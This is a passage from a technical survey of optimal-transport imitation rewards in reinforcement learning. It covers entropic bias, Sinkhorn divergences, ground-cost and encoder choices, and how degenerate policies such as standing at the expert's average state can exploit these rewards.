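where ȳ is the expert's average state and V is the average squared distance of the expert's states from ȳ. The best place for the agent at every step is therefore ȳ, whether or not the expert ever went there. An agent that stays at ȳ has a transport cost of V, and a perfect copy has a cost of 2V. With the cosine distance, the best direction for the agent's vector is the average of the expert's unit vectors.

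In the running example, the expert visits 0, 1 and 2, so the average state is 1 and V is 2/3. In the limit of heavy smoothing, standing at 1 costs 2/3 and perfect imitation costs 4/3. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the general case, where the cost approaches the average ground cost over all pairs, and this average is not a distance.

For a finite ε, the symmetry of the perfect copy's table reduces the marginal constraints to one quadratic equation. Its transport cost is

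(4/3) [q + 2(1 − q)/(1 + exp(4/ε))], with q = 2 / (3 + √(1 + 8 cosh(2/ε)))

The cost of standing at 1 is 2/3 for every ε, because its coupling is always uniform. With ground costs ranging from 0 to 4, copying the expert has the same cost at ε ≈ 2.2. For larger ε, a learner that maximises the ordinary per-step reward does better by standing still than by copying the expert.

If the score also includes the ε KL term, the tie comes much earlier, at about 0.91. The table gives the perfect copy's cost with and without this term, and the standing agent's Sinkhorn divergence, a corrected score explained below. All values are calculated from the running example and are not experimental results.

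| ε | Perfect copy, transport cost only | Perfect copy, with KL term | Standing at 1, either score | Standing at 1, Sinkhorn divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| ∞ | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

The pull arises because smoothing spreads each agent state's mass over several expert states. With squared distance and a fixed plan, the position that minimizes an agent state's transport cost is the weighted average of the expert states it is matched to. If the agent copies the expert perfectly, an exact plan matches each state only to itself, so nothing moves. A smoothed plan also matches the agent's state at 0 to the expert's states at 1 and 2, which pulls it to the right. Similarly, the agent's state at 2 is pulled to the left.

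### How the pull grows with ε

The size of the effect has a simple formula when the distributions are normal. Suppose the agent's positions on a line follow a normal distribution with variance v, and the expert's follow one with the same mean and variance σ². Janati, Muzellec and colleagues (2020) proved in *Entropic Optimal Transport between Unbalanced Gaussian Measures has a Closed Form* that the smoothed problem between two normal distributions has an exact formula. The results below for the best variance come from a separate calculation, not from that paper.

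The coupling is itself normal, so the only unknown is the covariance c between matched positions. With squared distance,

transport cost = v + σ² − 2c

KL term = −½ log(1 − c²/(vσ²))

Minimising the transport cost plus ε times the KL term over c gives

vσ² − c² = εc/2, so c = √(ε²/16 + vσ²) − ε/4

Now let the agent choose v. If the score includes the KL term, the effect of v through c drops out, because c already minimises that score. The slope of the score is then 1 − c/v, so the best agent has c = v. Substituting this into the equation for c gives

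best v = σ² − ε/2

The best agent collapses to the mean when ε reaches 2σ².

If the score is the transport cost alone, c no longer minimises it, and its dependence on v has to stay in the calculation. The slope is 1 − σ²/√(ε²/16 + vσ²), which is zero when

best v = σ² − ε²/(16σ²)

Here the collapse comes at ε = 4σ². For an expert variance of 1, the best-scoring agent has these variances:

| ε | Score with KL term | Transport cost only |
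|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out the KL term makes a large difference when ε is small, because the shrinkage then grows with ε² instead of ε. Luo and colleagues, Papagiannis and Li, and *FOCUS* all leave it out. They use the smoothed problem to find P, then compute the agent's reward from C and P alone.

As ε grows, a perfect copy stops scoring better than standing still before the best variance reaches zero. On transport cost alone, the two tie at ε = 3σ². The running example has a variance of 2/3, so the formula predicts a tie at ε = 2.0, close to the actual value of 2.2.

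The Gaussian formula is less reliable when the expert's states are few and far apart. If the score is transport cost alone, the bias can then point away from the average state. At ε = 0.5 in the running example, an agent that visits −0.1, 1 and 2.1 has a transport cost of 0.146, slightly below the perfect copy's 0.150. Stretching the path raises the transport cost of the wrong matches, so the plan puts less mass on them, and this lowers the total by more than the stretching adds. When the score includes the KL term, a slight contraction always scores better than a perfect copy in this example.

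Leaving the KL term out of the score does not help if a program treats P as a constant when it differentiates the transport cost. The slope is then still proportional to 1 − c/v, so the agent settles at a variance of σ² − ε/2, as it would with the KL term included. *FOCUS* avoids this by differentiating through the Sinkhorn iterations as well as the costs.

Papagiannis and Li control smoothing by limiting the coupling's KL term to at most β instead of giving it a weight, so a small β means heavy smoothing. In the Gaussian case, this limit fixes the correlation between matched positions, and the agent's best variance is (1 − e^(−2β))σ². This variance is below σ² for every finite β and reaches zero only when β is 0.

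### What the literature calls entropic bias

Researchers in optimal transport call this effect entropic bias. *Sinkhorn Divergences for Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2019) gives the general result that for every ε above 0, some other distribution has a lower smoothed cost to the target than the target has to itself. *FlowPool* (2021), which uses transport to summarise graphs, describes how points moved to minimise the smoothed cost end up covering a smaller region than the target. This matches the contraction in the Gaussian case. Both papers discuss scores that include the smoothing term, so their results apply to the ordinary imitation reward only by analogy.

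Smoothing can also have the opposite effect and blur an average of several distributions, as Janati, Cuturi and Gramfort (2020) found in *Debiased Sinkhorn barycenters*. They trace the bias to the reference used to measure entropy. The Gaussian calculation is consistent with this, since replacing the KL term with the plain negative entropy of a continuous density changes the best variance from σ² − ε/2 to σ² + ε/2. For trajectories with a fixed number of states, though, the two terms differ only by a constant, so the choice of reference doesn't change which trajectory scores best.

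### The Sinkhorn divergence

The standard correction subtracts half of each side's smoothed cost to itself:

S(agent, expert) = OT_ε(agent, expert) − ½ OT_ε(agent, agent) − ½ OT_ε(expert, expert)

OT_ε is the smoothed cost with the KL term included. The expert's own term is the same for every agent trajectory, so it only sets the zero point. The agent's own term removes the bias by rewarding the agent for spreading out. In the Gaussian case, its slope cancels the slope of the first term exactly when v = σ². *Debiaser Beware* (2022) notes that only a perfect copy scores 0.

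According to *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (2018), researchers introduced this correction more or less empirically and assumed that it behaved like a proper measure of difference.

A large ε still causes problems after the bias is removed. In the running example, the Sinkhorn divergence of standing at 1 falls from 0.67 without smoothing to 0.11 at ε = 4. It approaches 0 as ε grows, because with squared distance the limit depends only on the two average states, which are equal here. A learner with noisy reward estimates could easily miss such a small difference. With plain distance, the limit for the standing agent is 2/9, so some of the penalty remains.

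The divergence is a single number for the whole trajectory, but the Sinkhorn multipliers offer a way to divide it into steps. Define the potentials f_t = ε log(T u_t) and g_j = ε log(T' v_j). The smoothed cost is then the average of the f_t plus the average of the g_j. Matching the agent with itself gives one potential p_t per agent state, and matching the expert with itself gives one potential q_j per expert state. A per-step reward is then

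r_t = −(1/T) [f_t − p_t + average over j of (g_j − q_j)]

These rewards add up to −S. *Debiaser Beware* defines the differences f_t − p_t and g_j − q_j as debiased potentials, but dividing the expert's part equally among the agent's steps is a choice made for this construction. With this choice, a perfect copy earns 0 at every step, and at ε = 1 an agent standing at 1 earns about −0.11 per step. None of the imitation methods described so far uses this reward. It needs an extra Sinkhorn computation on a T × T table for each agent trajectory.

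The closest test on a robot's path is a planning study, *Flow Matching Ergodic Coverage* (Sun, Pinosky and Murphey, 2025). It planned paths that spend time in each region in proportion to a target distribution, adjusting them with the gradient of the Sinkhorn divergence at each time step. Over 100 trials on ten icon-shaped targets, the average coverage error was 0.001, compared with 0.0023 and 0.0028 for two methods that did not use transport. Reducing ε from 1.0 to 0.01 improved coverage but raised the time per iteration from 4.2 to 6.3 milliseconds. The planner knew the robot's dynamics, so these results don't show how well a reinforcement learner would do with the same score.

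Coverage also doesn't depend on the order of visits, but imitation often does. The Sinkhorn divergence, like the ordinary transport cost, doesn't account for order. The reversed walk 2, 1, 0 contains the same states as the expert's walk, so its divergence is 0. Mistakes in the ground cost also affect the divergence. If C assigns zero distance between a peg in the box and a peg behind it, subtracting the self-costs cannot separate them.

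### Stopping the Sinkhorn algorithm early

A program that stops before the row and column sums have both settled returns a table that breaks one of the marginal constraints. If it stops after a row update, every agent state has its full mass, but some expert states may have received too little. After only one row update, each agent state spreads its mass over the expert states nearest to it. For small ε, this is nearest-neighbour matching, which doesn't penalise the agent for parking at one expert state.

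Even one column update removes the advantage of an agent that never moves. All the agent's rows are identical, so the update gives every expert state the right amount from every agent state. However, the agent can regain the advantage by briefly moving to another state.

Suppose the expert visits positions 0, 1 and 2, and the agent takes 30 steps, 29 at position 0 and one at position 1. With squared distance and ε = 0.02, the correct transport cost is about 1.57, but the computed cost after five rounds and a final row update is 0.017. Each column update takes the mass for positions 1 and 2 almost entirely from the single step at 1, and the next row update scales that step's mass back to 1/30 of the total. The 29 steps at 0 remain matched to the expert's starting position and add nothing to the cost.

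An agent that follows the expert's whole route but is off by 0.15 at every step has a cost of 0.0225, so the parked agent scores higher. If the program stops after a column update instead, the parked agent's cost is 0.33, which is still far too low. The row sums are also wrong, with one step carrying two thirds of the mass.

This example needs about 50 rounds to converge. The number grows in proportion to 1/ε, so reducing ε to limit the pull towards the average state requires more rounds. A program can detect a failure to converge by adding up the rows and columns of the table it returns. The example is constructed and does not come from a training run.

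### Values used in practice

Few papers report enough detail to say how strongly they smooth the coupling.

| Method | Ground cost | Smoothing | Sinkhorn iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FOCUS* | Mean squared difference or cosine, on normalised features | ε = 0.05 | 100 |
| OOPS, as run in *FOCUS* | Between pairs of consecutive states | ε = 0.05 | 1,000 |
| Luo and colleagues | Cosine | Not listed | Not listed |
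| Papagiannis and Li | Cosine, on learned features | Limit β, no value listed | Not listed |
| Sun and colleagues (path planning) | Distance between positions | ε = 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 compared | Not listed |

OOPS is an earlier imitation method that *FOCUS* uses as a comparison.

In *FOCUS*, the features have a variance of about 1 across the expert data, so the mean squared difference between two randomly chosen expert transitions averages about 2, or 40 times ε (0.05). Transitions one step apart are much closer than that, so the smoothing mainly blurs neighbouring moments. Each comparison covers 32 steps, and ε log 32 is about 0.17. For OOPS, which compares whole episodes of 1,000 steps, ε log 1000 is about 0.35.

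The same ε would be risky for a ground cost with a narrower range. If the running example's costs were scaled down from a maximum of 4 to 0.1, standing still would tie with a perfect copy at ε = 0.055. Camera images from one fixed viewpoint could plausibly produce costs this small, because most of the picture doesn't change.

The *FOCUS* agents showed no sign of collapse. Across four simulated walking and hopping tasks, the two versions that used optimal transport reached between 82% and 99% of the expert's return. But some of the couplings recorded during training were diffuse, even at ε = 0.05.

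Papagiannis and Li report one result that looks more like a degenerate policy. They trained agents with a fixed cosine cost to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With two demonstrations, the agent's smoothed transport cost was 0.036, but its return was only 265, compared with the expert's 3,355. Their full method, which learns the ground cost, matched the expert's return but had a worse transport cost, 0.073, when measured with the same fixed cosine cost. With 8 and 32 demonstrations, however, the fixed-cost agents had much higher transport costs, 0.552 and 0.777, and Papagiannis and Li describe the fixed cost as doing badly on both measures. The 0.036 could be a fluke or a misprint. They also did not vary the smoothing, so the ground cost may be responsible for the result instead.

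### A uniform coupling that works offline

Luo and colleagues tested the extreme case. They replaced the optimised coupling with a uniform one, so each state's reward depended on its average cost to all the expert's states. They trained agents offline on nine datasets of simulated locomotion. The medium-expert datasets mix trajectories from a mediocre policy and an expert one, and the medium-replay datasets contain experience that an agent collected while learning. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

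| Dataset | Optimised coupling | Uniform coupling |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 93.2 | 89.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 109.3 | 106.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 84.8 | 69.8 |

The uniform coupling scored slightly higher on four of the nine datasets, but its total was 661, compared with about 686 for the optimised coupling. Hopper medium-replay accounts for 15 of the 25 points between them. Luo and colleagues conclude that similarity to the expert's states is often a good enough reward by itself, but that the optimised coupling gives better and more consistent results.

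This does not show that a uniform coupling would be safe for an agent that collects its own experience. An offline learner needs a reward that correctly ranks the behaviour in its dataset. Suppose the dataset for the running example contains only the walk 0, 1, 2 and a walk in the wrong direction, 0, −1, −2. Under a uniform coupling, their costs are 1.33 and 5.33, so the ranking is correct. Standing at 1 would earn a higher reward than either walk, but neither stored walk does that, so an offline learner has little opportunity to discover it.

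An online learner can search for a state close to the average. It needs to find only one such state and stay there. A uniform coupling makes the search easier because each step's reward depends only on the current state, not on the rest of the trajectory.

Locomotion may also be an unusually favourable test. If the states include velocities, the average state of a running expert has a high forward speed, so an agent can't stay close to it by standing still. But when a robot arm carries an object from one place to another, its average position is somewhere in between, and an agent could reach that position and hover there for the whole episode. Luo and colleagues ran the uniform coupling only on stored data, so their results can't show whether an online agent would learn to hover like this.

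## The ground cost: states the reward cannot tell apart

Whatever the matching rule or value of ε, the reward depends on the states only through the table of ground costs, C. If two agent states have the same ground cost to every expert state, replacing one with the other therefore leaves C, the coupling and the reward at every step unchanged. A band mask or ORCA's coverage score cannot tell them apart either, because both start from C.

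Replacing a state with another at zero ground cost from it never changes the reward. If C is a true distance, this follows from the triangle inequality, by which C(x,y) and C(x′,y) can differ by at most C(x,x′). Squared distance and cosine distance are not true distances, but the result still holds because zero cost means that the two vectors are identical under squared distance, or point in the same direction under cosine distance. The embedding therefore determines which states an agent can swap without affecting its reward.

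The reward can also fail to distinguish states that are far apart. Suppose the expert walks along a straight line through (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0). The points (1,1) and (1,−1) are the same distance from each of these states. If there is a steep drop on one side of the path, the reward does not favor straying to the safe side.

Exact equivalence is less common than near-equivalence, where a difference that decides whether the task succeeds has a small ground cost. If replacing a state changes its cost to each expert state by at most δ, then replacing k of the agent's T states changes the exact transport cost by at most δk/T. This is because the old plan still satisfies the marginal constraints, and its cost changes by at most δk/T.

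This small cost matters when the agent cannot copy the demonstration exactly. Suppose a robot must put a peg in a box that has moved since the demonstration. One agent replays the demonstrated movements and misses. Its images differ from those of a success only in the last 10 of 100 steps, by 0.02 each, which adds 0.002 to the transport cost. Another agent adjusts its approach and succeeds, but its arm is slightly out of place for 50 steps, at 0.005 each, which adds 0.0025, so the agent that misses the box scores higher.

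A designer can check for this problem before training by comparing ground costs. If the ground cost between a successful ending and a near miss is no larger than the ground cost between two successful endings, the reward cannot reliably favour success.

### Cosine distance and unchanging backgrounds

Cosine distance ignores the length of a vector. If the expert's hand moves through (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), all three vectors point the same way and every entry of C is 0. An agent that stands at (1,1) for the whole episode gets a reward of 0, the same as a perfect copy. This result depends on where the designer put the origin. With the origin at (2,2), the first and last positions become (−1,−1) and (1,1), which point in opposite directions and have a ground cost of 2, the maximum.

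Images rarely give such clean cases, but they often share a large unchanging background. Suppose the embedding is (10, x), where 10 represents the background and x is the position, and the expert visits x = 0, 1 and 2. The cosine cost from (10, 0) is 0 to itself, 0.0050 to (10, 1) and 0.0194 to (10, 2). An agent that never moves from x = 0 therefore has an average cost of only 0.0081.

| Ground cost | Agent never moves (0, 0, 0) | Agent stops halfway (0, 1, 1) |
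|---|---|---|
| Squared distance on (10, x) | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Cosine on (10, x) | 0.0081 | 0.0016 |
| Cosine on (10, 10x) | 0.28 | 0.017 |

The background cancels in the subtraction, so it has no effect on squared distance. For small movements, the cosine cost is close to the squared distance divided by 200, so the agents rank almost the same in the first two rows. With an exact coupling, dividing every cost by 200 would not change which trajectory scores best.

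Problems arise from quantities that do not shrink with the costs, such as the error in the learner's reward estimates or the smoothing weight ε. At ε = 0.05, a value that published methods use, a perfect copy has a transport cost of 0.0056 under the cosine distance on (10, x), while an agent standing still at x = 1 has a cost of 0.0032 and so earns the higher reward.

Multiplying x by 10 before taking the cosine raises the cost of never moving to 0.28, but the vectors then turn through 45 degrees between x = 0 and x = 1 and only another 18 degrees between x = 1 and x = 2. As a result, the cost of stopping halfway is now about a sixteenth of the cost of never moving, down from a fifth.

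Centring subtracts the expert's average vector, (10, 1), which removes the background but makes other states indistinguishable. The three expert vectors become (0,−1), (0,0) and (0,1). Every position below 1 now has a vector in the same direction as position 0, and every position above 1 has one in the same direction as position 2. An agent that moves from 0.9 through 1 to 1.1 therefore has the same cost as the expert. The middle vector has no direction, so its cost depends on how the program handles vectors of length zero.

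Dividing each feature by its standard deviation has a different drawback, because it can magnify small changes in the background. A constant background has a standard deviation of zero, so programs usually add a small number to the divisor. If that number is 0.01, a flicker of 0.1 in the background becomes a difference of 10.

Designers sometimes want the cost to ignore a vector's length. If dimmer lighting halves every feature, the vector keeps its direction, so the cosine cost stays at 0, while squared distance would penalise the agent for the lighting.

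### Raw states

When a simulator reports positions, velocities and joint angles, a designer can compute distances between states without an encoder. Euclidean distance then gives zero cost only to identical states, but the choice of units determines which differences have almost no cost. If a gripper closes by 4 centimetres to grasp an object, failing to close it adds 0.04² = 0.0016 to the squared distance in metres, less than the 0.0025 added by holding the hand 5 centimetres from the right place. Zhu and colleagues recommend normalising mixed units so that no coordinate dominates, and using task-specific distances where they exist.

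How the cost grows with distance also matters. Suppose a task-critical difference has size 0.01 and an ordinary deviation has size 1. The critical difference's cost is a ten-thousandth of the ordinary deviation's under squared distance, a hundredth under plain distance, and a tenth under the square root of distance. All three costs separate the same states, but the square root gives small differences more relative weight.

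*Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2023) tested these choices on five simulated walking and running tasks. Its method, Observational Off-Policy Sinkhorn (OOPS), uses the square root of Euclidean distance and matches pairs of consecutive states. The table gives the percentage change in the agent's return from altering one part of the method, using ten demonstrations and five training runs per task.

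| Change to OOPS | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | −4.6 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −2.0 | −22.8 |
| Squared distance | −36.5 | −21.8 | −11.9 | −16.1 | −47.9 |
| Cosine distance | +0.1 | −10.0 | −4.1 | −2.8 | −34.6 |
| Adversarially learned cost | −21.1 | −76.6 | −101.8 | −17.7 | −97.9 |
| Single states instead of pairs | +0.1 | −33.9 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

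On every task, the square root of the distance did better than plain distance, which did better than squared distance. This fits the argument about small differences, although Chang and colleagues did not test that argument. They attribute the benefit to playing down large differences in magnitude, which vary widely in Humanoid's high-dimensional states.

They also checked whether the transport reward tracks the true reward by adding increasing amounts of noise to the expert's policy and scoring the results. The two rewards correlated strongly on every task, which shows that the transport reward falls as noise makes a good policy worse. The check does not rule out a high score for behaviour quite unlike the expert's, which a learner might find by searching for reward.

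Papagiannis and Li provide some evidence that a cosine cost on raw states and actions can rank trained agents badly. With eight demonstrations on Humanoid, an agent trained by behaviour cloning had a transport cost of 0.336 and a return of 1,462. An agent trained by Sinkhorn Imitation Learning had a slightly higher cost, 0.379, but about three times the return, 4,456. An agent trained by AIRL, an adversarial method that does not use transport, had the highest cost, 1.015, but still had a return of 3,897. The returns varied widely between test episodes.

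Papagiannis and Li argue that the transport cost can be a more reliable measure than the return, because the aim is to match the expert's distribution of states and actions. That holds only if the ground cost gives weight to the differences that matter. On Humanoid, the agent ranked best by transport cost earned less than a quarter of the expert's return.

### Image encoders

A frozen encoder trained on other images may not pick up the few pixels that show whether a gripper is holding an object, because its training may not have required it to. When Haldar and colleagues used MVP, a general-purpose encoder of this kind, to compute transport rewards for manipulation, the success rate was near zero. *What Matters to You?* (2023) reports consistent results.

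An encoder trained on videos of the task can still fail to distinguish states that differ in ways the user cares about. *What Matters to You?* discusses an encoder based on temporal cycle-consistency, which learns to align videos of the same task by stage of progress. If the robot happens to push a single object towards the goal, the image looks more like the goal image, so the agent earns more reward even when the user does not want objects pushed that way. This is the paper's explanation for the encoder's poor performance, not a separate measurement of what agents learned.

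Training the encoder along with the policy ties it more closely to the task. *What Matters to You?* credits the success of Haldar and colleagues' rewards to fine-tuning the encoder through behaviour cloning. A cloning loss only requires the encoder to separate states in which the expert acts differently. If the expert drives down a corridor at constant speed, a single vector for the whole corridor would be enough to predict its actions. An agent that stopped at the entrance would then lose no reward by missing the rest of the corridor. Networks usually retain more information than the loss requires, but they are not guaranteed to.

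The encoder must not be trained to increase the transport reward, because the easiest way to increase it is to map every state to the same vector, which makes every cost zero.

*What Matters to You?* proposes Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), which fine-tunes the encoder on people's comparisons of robot behaviour videos so that its distances reflect what those people care about. RAPL then freezes the encoder and computes an ordinary transport reward. In one experiment, it used 150 preference queries, while the cycle-consistency encoder it was compared with used 500 demonstrations.

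A follow-up, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), keeps the transport reward and changes only the encoder, so differences between agents come from the embedding. RAPL matched the true reward on an obstacle-avoidance task and outperformed the other visual rewards on an object-grouping task. The paper also adds a harder version of the grouping task, with visual distractors irrelevant to the user's preferences.

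The encoder can only learn from preferences about differences that appear in the comparisons. If no video shows a peg landing behind the box, people cannot judge that outcome a failure, and the encoder may continue to treat it as a success.

### Costs learned against the agent

Sinkhorn Imitation Learning trains its embedding network against the agent, so its ground cost can separate states that a fixed cost merges. For example, if the agent never moves from (10,0), the network can learn to ignore the background and amplify x.

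Papagiannis and Li compared the learned cost with a fixed cosine cost on raw states and actions. The fixed cost did as badly on the other four tasks as on Hopper.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Expert's return | Learned cost | Fixed cosine cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2 | 4,727 | 4,665 | −1,644 |
| Walker2d, 2 | 3,496 | 3,566 | 61 |
| Ant, 2 | 5,063 | 4,982 | 1,482 |
| Humanoid, 8 | 6,303 | 4,456 | 448 |

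In most cases this looks like a failure of the learner, because a trajectory with a better score existed and the learner did not find it. In all four rows, the agent trained on the fixed cost also ended with a higher transport cost, measured under that same fixed cost, than the agent trained on the learned cost. On Walker2d, for example, the values were 0.538 and 0.080.

One exception is HalfCheetah with 32 demonstrations, where the agent trained on the fixed cost had a lower transport cost than the other agent (0.424 against 0.685) but a much lower return (−1,221 against 4,796). If these figures are correct, the agent learned a degenerate policy in training. However, the paper lists exactly the same cost and spread for Ant, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

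Chang and colleagues found the opposite about learned costs. Adding the adversarial cost to OOPS reduced the return on all five tasks, by 18% to 102%, while using a fixed cosine cost reduced it by at most 35%. A fixed cosine cost can therefore work well with a different learner and a different choice of what to match. Papagiannis and Li also allowed more training, about 12.5 million interaction steps on most tasks, compared with one million for Chang and colleagues.

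The type of learner may matter too. Papagiannis and Li update the policy only from fresh trajectories, scored with the current cost. OOPS reuses old trajectories, whose stored rewards may come from earlier versions of the network. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Suppose the expert visits positions 0, 1 and 2, the agent stays at 0, and the network can map each position to any direction. The transport cost is then at most 4/3, which the network reaches only by pointing both 1 and 2 directly away from 0. This makes the ground cost between 1 and 2 zero, so an agent that visits 0, 1, 1 earns a reward of 0, the same as a perfect copy of the expert. Once the agent does this, the network can separate 1 from 2 and raise the cost of the same trajectory from 0 to 2/3.

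An adversarial cost thus separates the agent's current mistakes from the expert's behaviour, but it may fail to separate mistakes that the agent is not making. Sinkhorn Imitation Learning takes only one gradient step on the network for each policy update, so it is unlikely to reach a cost that ignores those other mistakes entirely, but its updates push the cost in that direction. An adversarial cost can also amplify harmless differences, such as a shadow that appears only in the agent's images.

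### Matching transitions

OOPS matches pairs of consecutive states, so it can distinguish two visits to the same place that lead in different directions. Matching pairs also raises the transport cost of parking. In the running example, an agent standing at 1 has a transport cost of 2/3 when the ground cost is the squared distance between single states, and 1 when it is the sum of the squared distances for both states in a pair.

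With one demonstration and no access to the expert's actions, OOPS reached 95% to 105% of the expert's return on four of the five walking and running tasks, and 74% on Humanoid. Matching single states instead of pairs of consecutive states made a substantial difference only on Walker2d, where the return fell by 34%. The states in these benchmarks already include velocities, which may be why adding the next state usually helps little. A still camera image contains no velocity, so pairs should help more with images.

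Using pairs does not help when the encoder gives two states the same vector. If a peg in the box and a peg behind it have the same vector, replacing one with the other leaves every pair unchanged. The reward can reflect the mistake only if the encoder distinguishes the approach to the wrong place from the approach to the right one.

### Measuring distance in time

Two points on either side of a wall may be a few centimetres apart and dozens of steps apart for an agent that has to walk round. A ground cost based on position treats them as nearly equivalent. Two recent methods address this with an intention-conditioned value function, or ICVF, a network that learns from sequences of states, without actions or rewards, which states tend to follow which. It predicts how readily an agent at s will reach another state s₊ while pursuing an intention z:

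V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

Here φ(s) and ψ(s₊) are embeddings, and T(z) is a matrix that depends on the intention. If two states have the same φ, the network predicts the same future from both. If they have the same ψ, it predicts that both are equally easy to reach from any given state.

Bobrin, Buzun and colleagues (2024), in *Align Your Intents*, use ψ as the embedding in Aligned Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport, or AILOT, the method that lets the agent skip the start of a demonstration. They argue that rewards computed on raw states can vary drastically depending on whether the designer picks cosine or Euclidean distance. In their embedding, the squared distance between two states on a trajectory grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps between them. The ground cost also looks k steps ahead:

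C(t,j) = ‖ψ(x_t) − ψ(y_j)‖² + ‖ψ(x_{t+k}) − ψ(y_{j+k})‖²

The look-ahead separates states that are close now but lead to different places. TemporalOT's window serves a similar purpose, but it averages over every step, while AILOT compares only the two ends. AILOT uses the embedding only to compute rewards for a separate offline learner. Bobrin and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier offline imitation methods on most standard benchmarks.

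Measuring distance in time also makes some different states nearly equivalent. A finger just above a button may be one step away from pressing it. If a 100-step demonstration ends with the press, an agent that matches every earlier state but stops just above the button has one state out of place, by one step. Without the look-ahead, the transport cost of this failure is a hundredth of the cost of being one step away from the matching expert state throughout the episode.

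AILOT's look-ahead reduces this problem, perhaps by accident. When t + k would run past the last step, the formula uses the last state instead. With k = 10 and step-by-step matching, an error in the final state enters 12 terms of the total cost, while an error in a middle state enters two.

An ordinary distance is also the same in both directions, even when a transition can't be reversed. An agent can knock a glass off a table in one step, but no number of steps will put it back, so any single distance between the two states must be wrong for one direction.

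*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses φ instead of ψ and computes no coupling. It uses a second formula for the Wasserstein distance: the largest gap in average score between the agent's and the expert's transitions that any function f can produce, if f changes no faster than distance. A network learns f, and the agent gets more reward where f is low. Transport theory calls this network a critic, although it does not estimate returns. Since f can change only a little over a short distance, transitions that are close in the embedding must receive similar rewards, so using a critic does not remove near-equivalence.

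Yang and colleagues trained the embedding on 10,000 pairs of consecutive states from random behaviour, 1% of the amount of data the agent later collects, and then froze it. They tested the method with one demonstration per task, on a scale where the expert scores between 88 and 117.

| Embedding | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICVF | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
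| CURL, which compares noisy copies of a state | 105.7 | 87.6 | 103.0 | 52.0 | 87.1 |
| None | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |

The gap was much larger in mazes when the agent started away from the demonstrated starting point. From the usual start in a medium-sized maze, the method scored 144.6 with the embedding and 117.9 without it. When noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 was added to the starting state, the scores were 143.4 and −17.0. This fits the argument about walls, though the paper does not report whether the failed agents were stuck against one.

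Adding the embedding to WDAIL, an earlier method that also learns a Wasserstein critic, reduced its average from 89.9 to 53.0. Random data also limits what the embedding can learn. An arm that moves at random will rarely pick anything up, so an embedding trained on its movements may not distinguish holding an object from hovering beside it. The main experiments cover locomotion and mazes, where this problem is less likely to arise.

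*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026) embeds whole trajectory segments to separate behaviours that look alike but have different dynamics. The reward depends on the distance to the nearest expert segments, so an agent could keep earning reward by repeating one well-matched segment indefinitely, although the method learns only from stored data.

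### Comparing distances within each trajectory

All these costs require the agent's and the expert's states to share a space. A robot with a different body or different sensors may have no such space in common with its demonstrator. Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, avoid the problem by never measuring the distance from an agent state to an expert state. Their method, Gromov-Wasserstein Imitation Learning, measures distances within each trajectory and looks for the coupling that makes them agree:

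min over P of Σ |d_E(y_j, y_j′) − d_A(x_t, x_t′)|² P(t,j) P(t′,j′)

The sum runs over all pairs of agent steps t, t′ and all pairs of expert steps j, j′. The functions d_E and d_A are the distances in the expert's and the agent's own spaces, and P satisfies both marginal constraints. The full method includes actions as well as states and gives each agent step a reward equal to minus its share of the sum.

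If the expert visits 0, 1 and 2, an agent that visits 5, 6 and 7 has a cost of 0, and so does one that visits 0, −1 and −2, because the distances between positions are the same as the expert's. Standing still has a cost of 4/3, since the distances between the agent's positions are all zero. In two dimensions, the agent can rotate, shift or mirror the whole path without changing the cost.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that the cost is zero exactly when the two policies are isometric, meaning that their states and actions can be matched one-to-one in a way that preserves all distances. They also prove that if the agent's environment is an isometric copy of the expert's, with matching rewards, dynamics and starting states, then the policy with the lowest cost is isometric to an optimal one.

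The theorem's guarantee is weaker than optimality. Suppose the agent and the expert have identical corridors, each symmetrical about the starting point, with a goal only at the right-hand end. The theorem's conditions hold, but walking left is isometric to walking right, so it has a cost of 0 even though it never reaches the goal. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that, in practice, training with several random seeds finds an optimal policy. Someone still has to identify that policy using other information, because the reward gives the mirrored policies the same score.

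The freedom is useful when nobody knows how directions in one space correspond to those in the other. If the agent's camera is upside down, a path that looks mirrored in its coordinates may be the correct behaviour. A policy can exploit this freedom when the task depends on absolute direction or position, as when a robot must put waste in the left-hand bin or drive on a particular side of the road.

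Zhu and colleagues mention a compromise, keypoint-guided transport, which uses a few known correspondences between the two spaces. On a line, two correspondences are enough to rule out every shift and reflection. For example, the designer could match the agent's 0 to the expert's 0 and the agent's 2 to the expert's 2. An agent at −1 is then 3 units from the second keypoint, while the expert at 1 is 1 unit from it, so the mirrored walk no longer matches.

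## When the reward is paid: during the episode, after it, or at its end

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when the transport cost ranks finished trajectories correctly, because the agent still has to work out which of its actions raised or lowered the cost. How well it can do this depends on when each reward arrives and how much of the trajectory that reward is computed from.

### Three payment schemes

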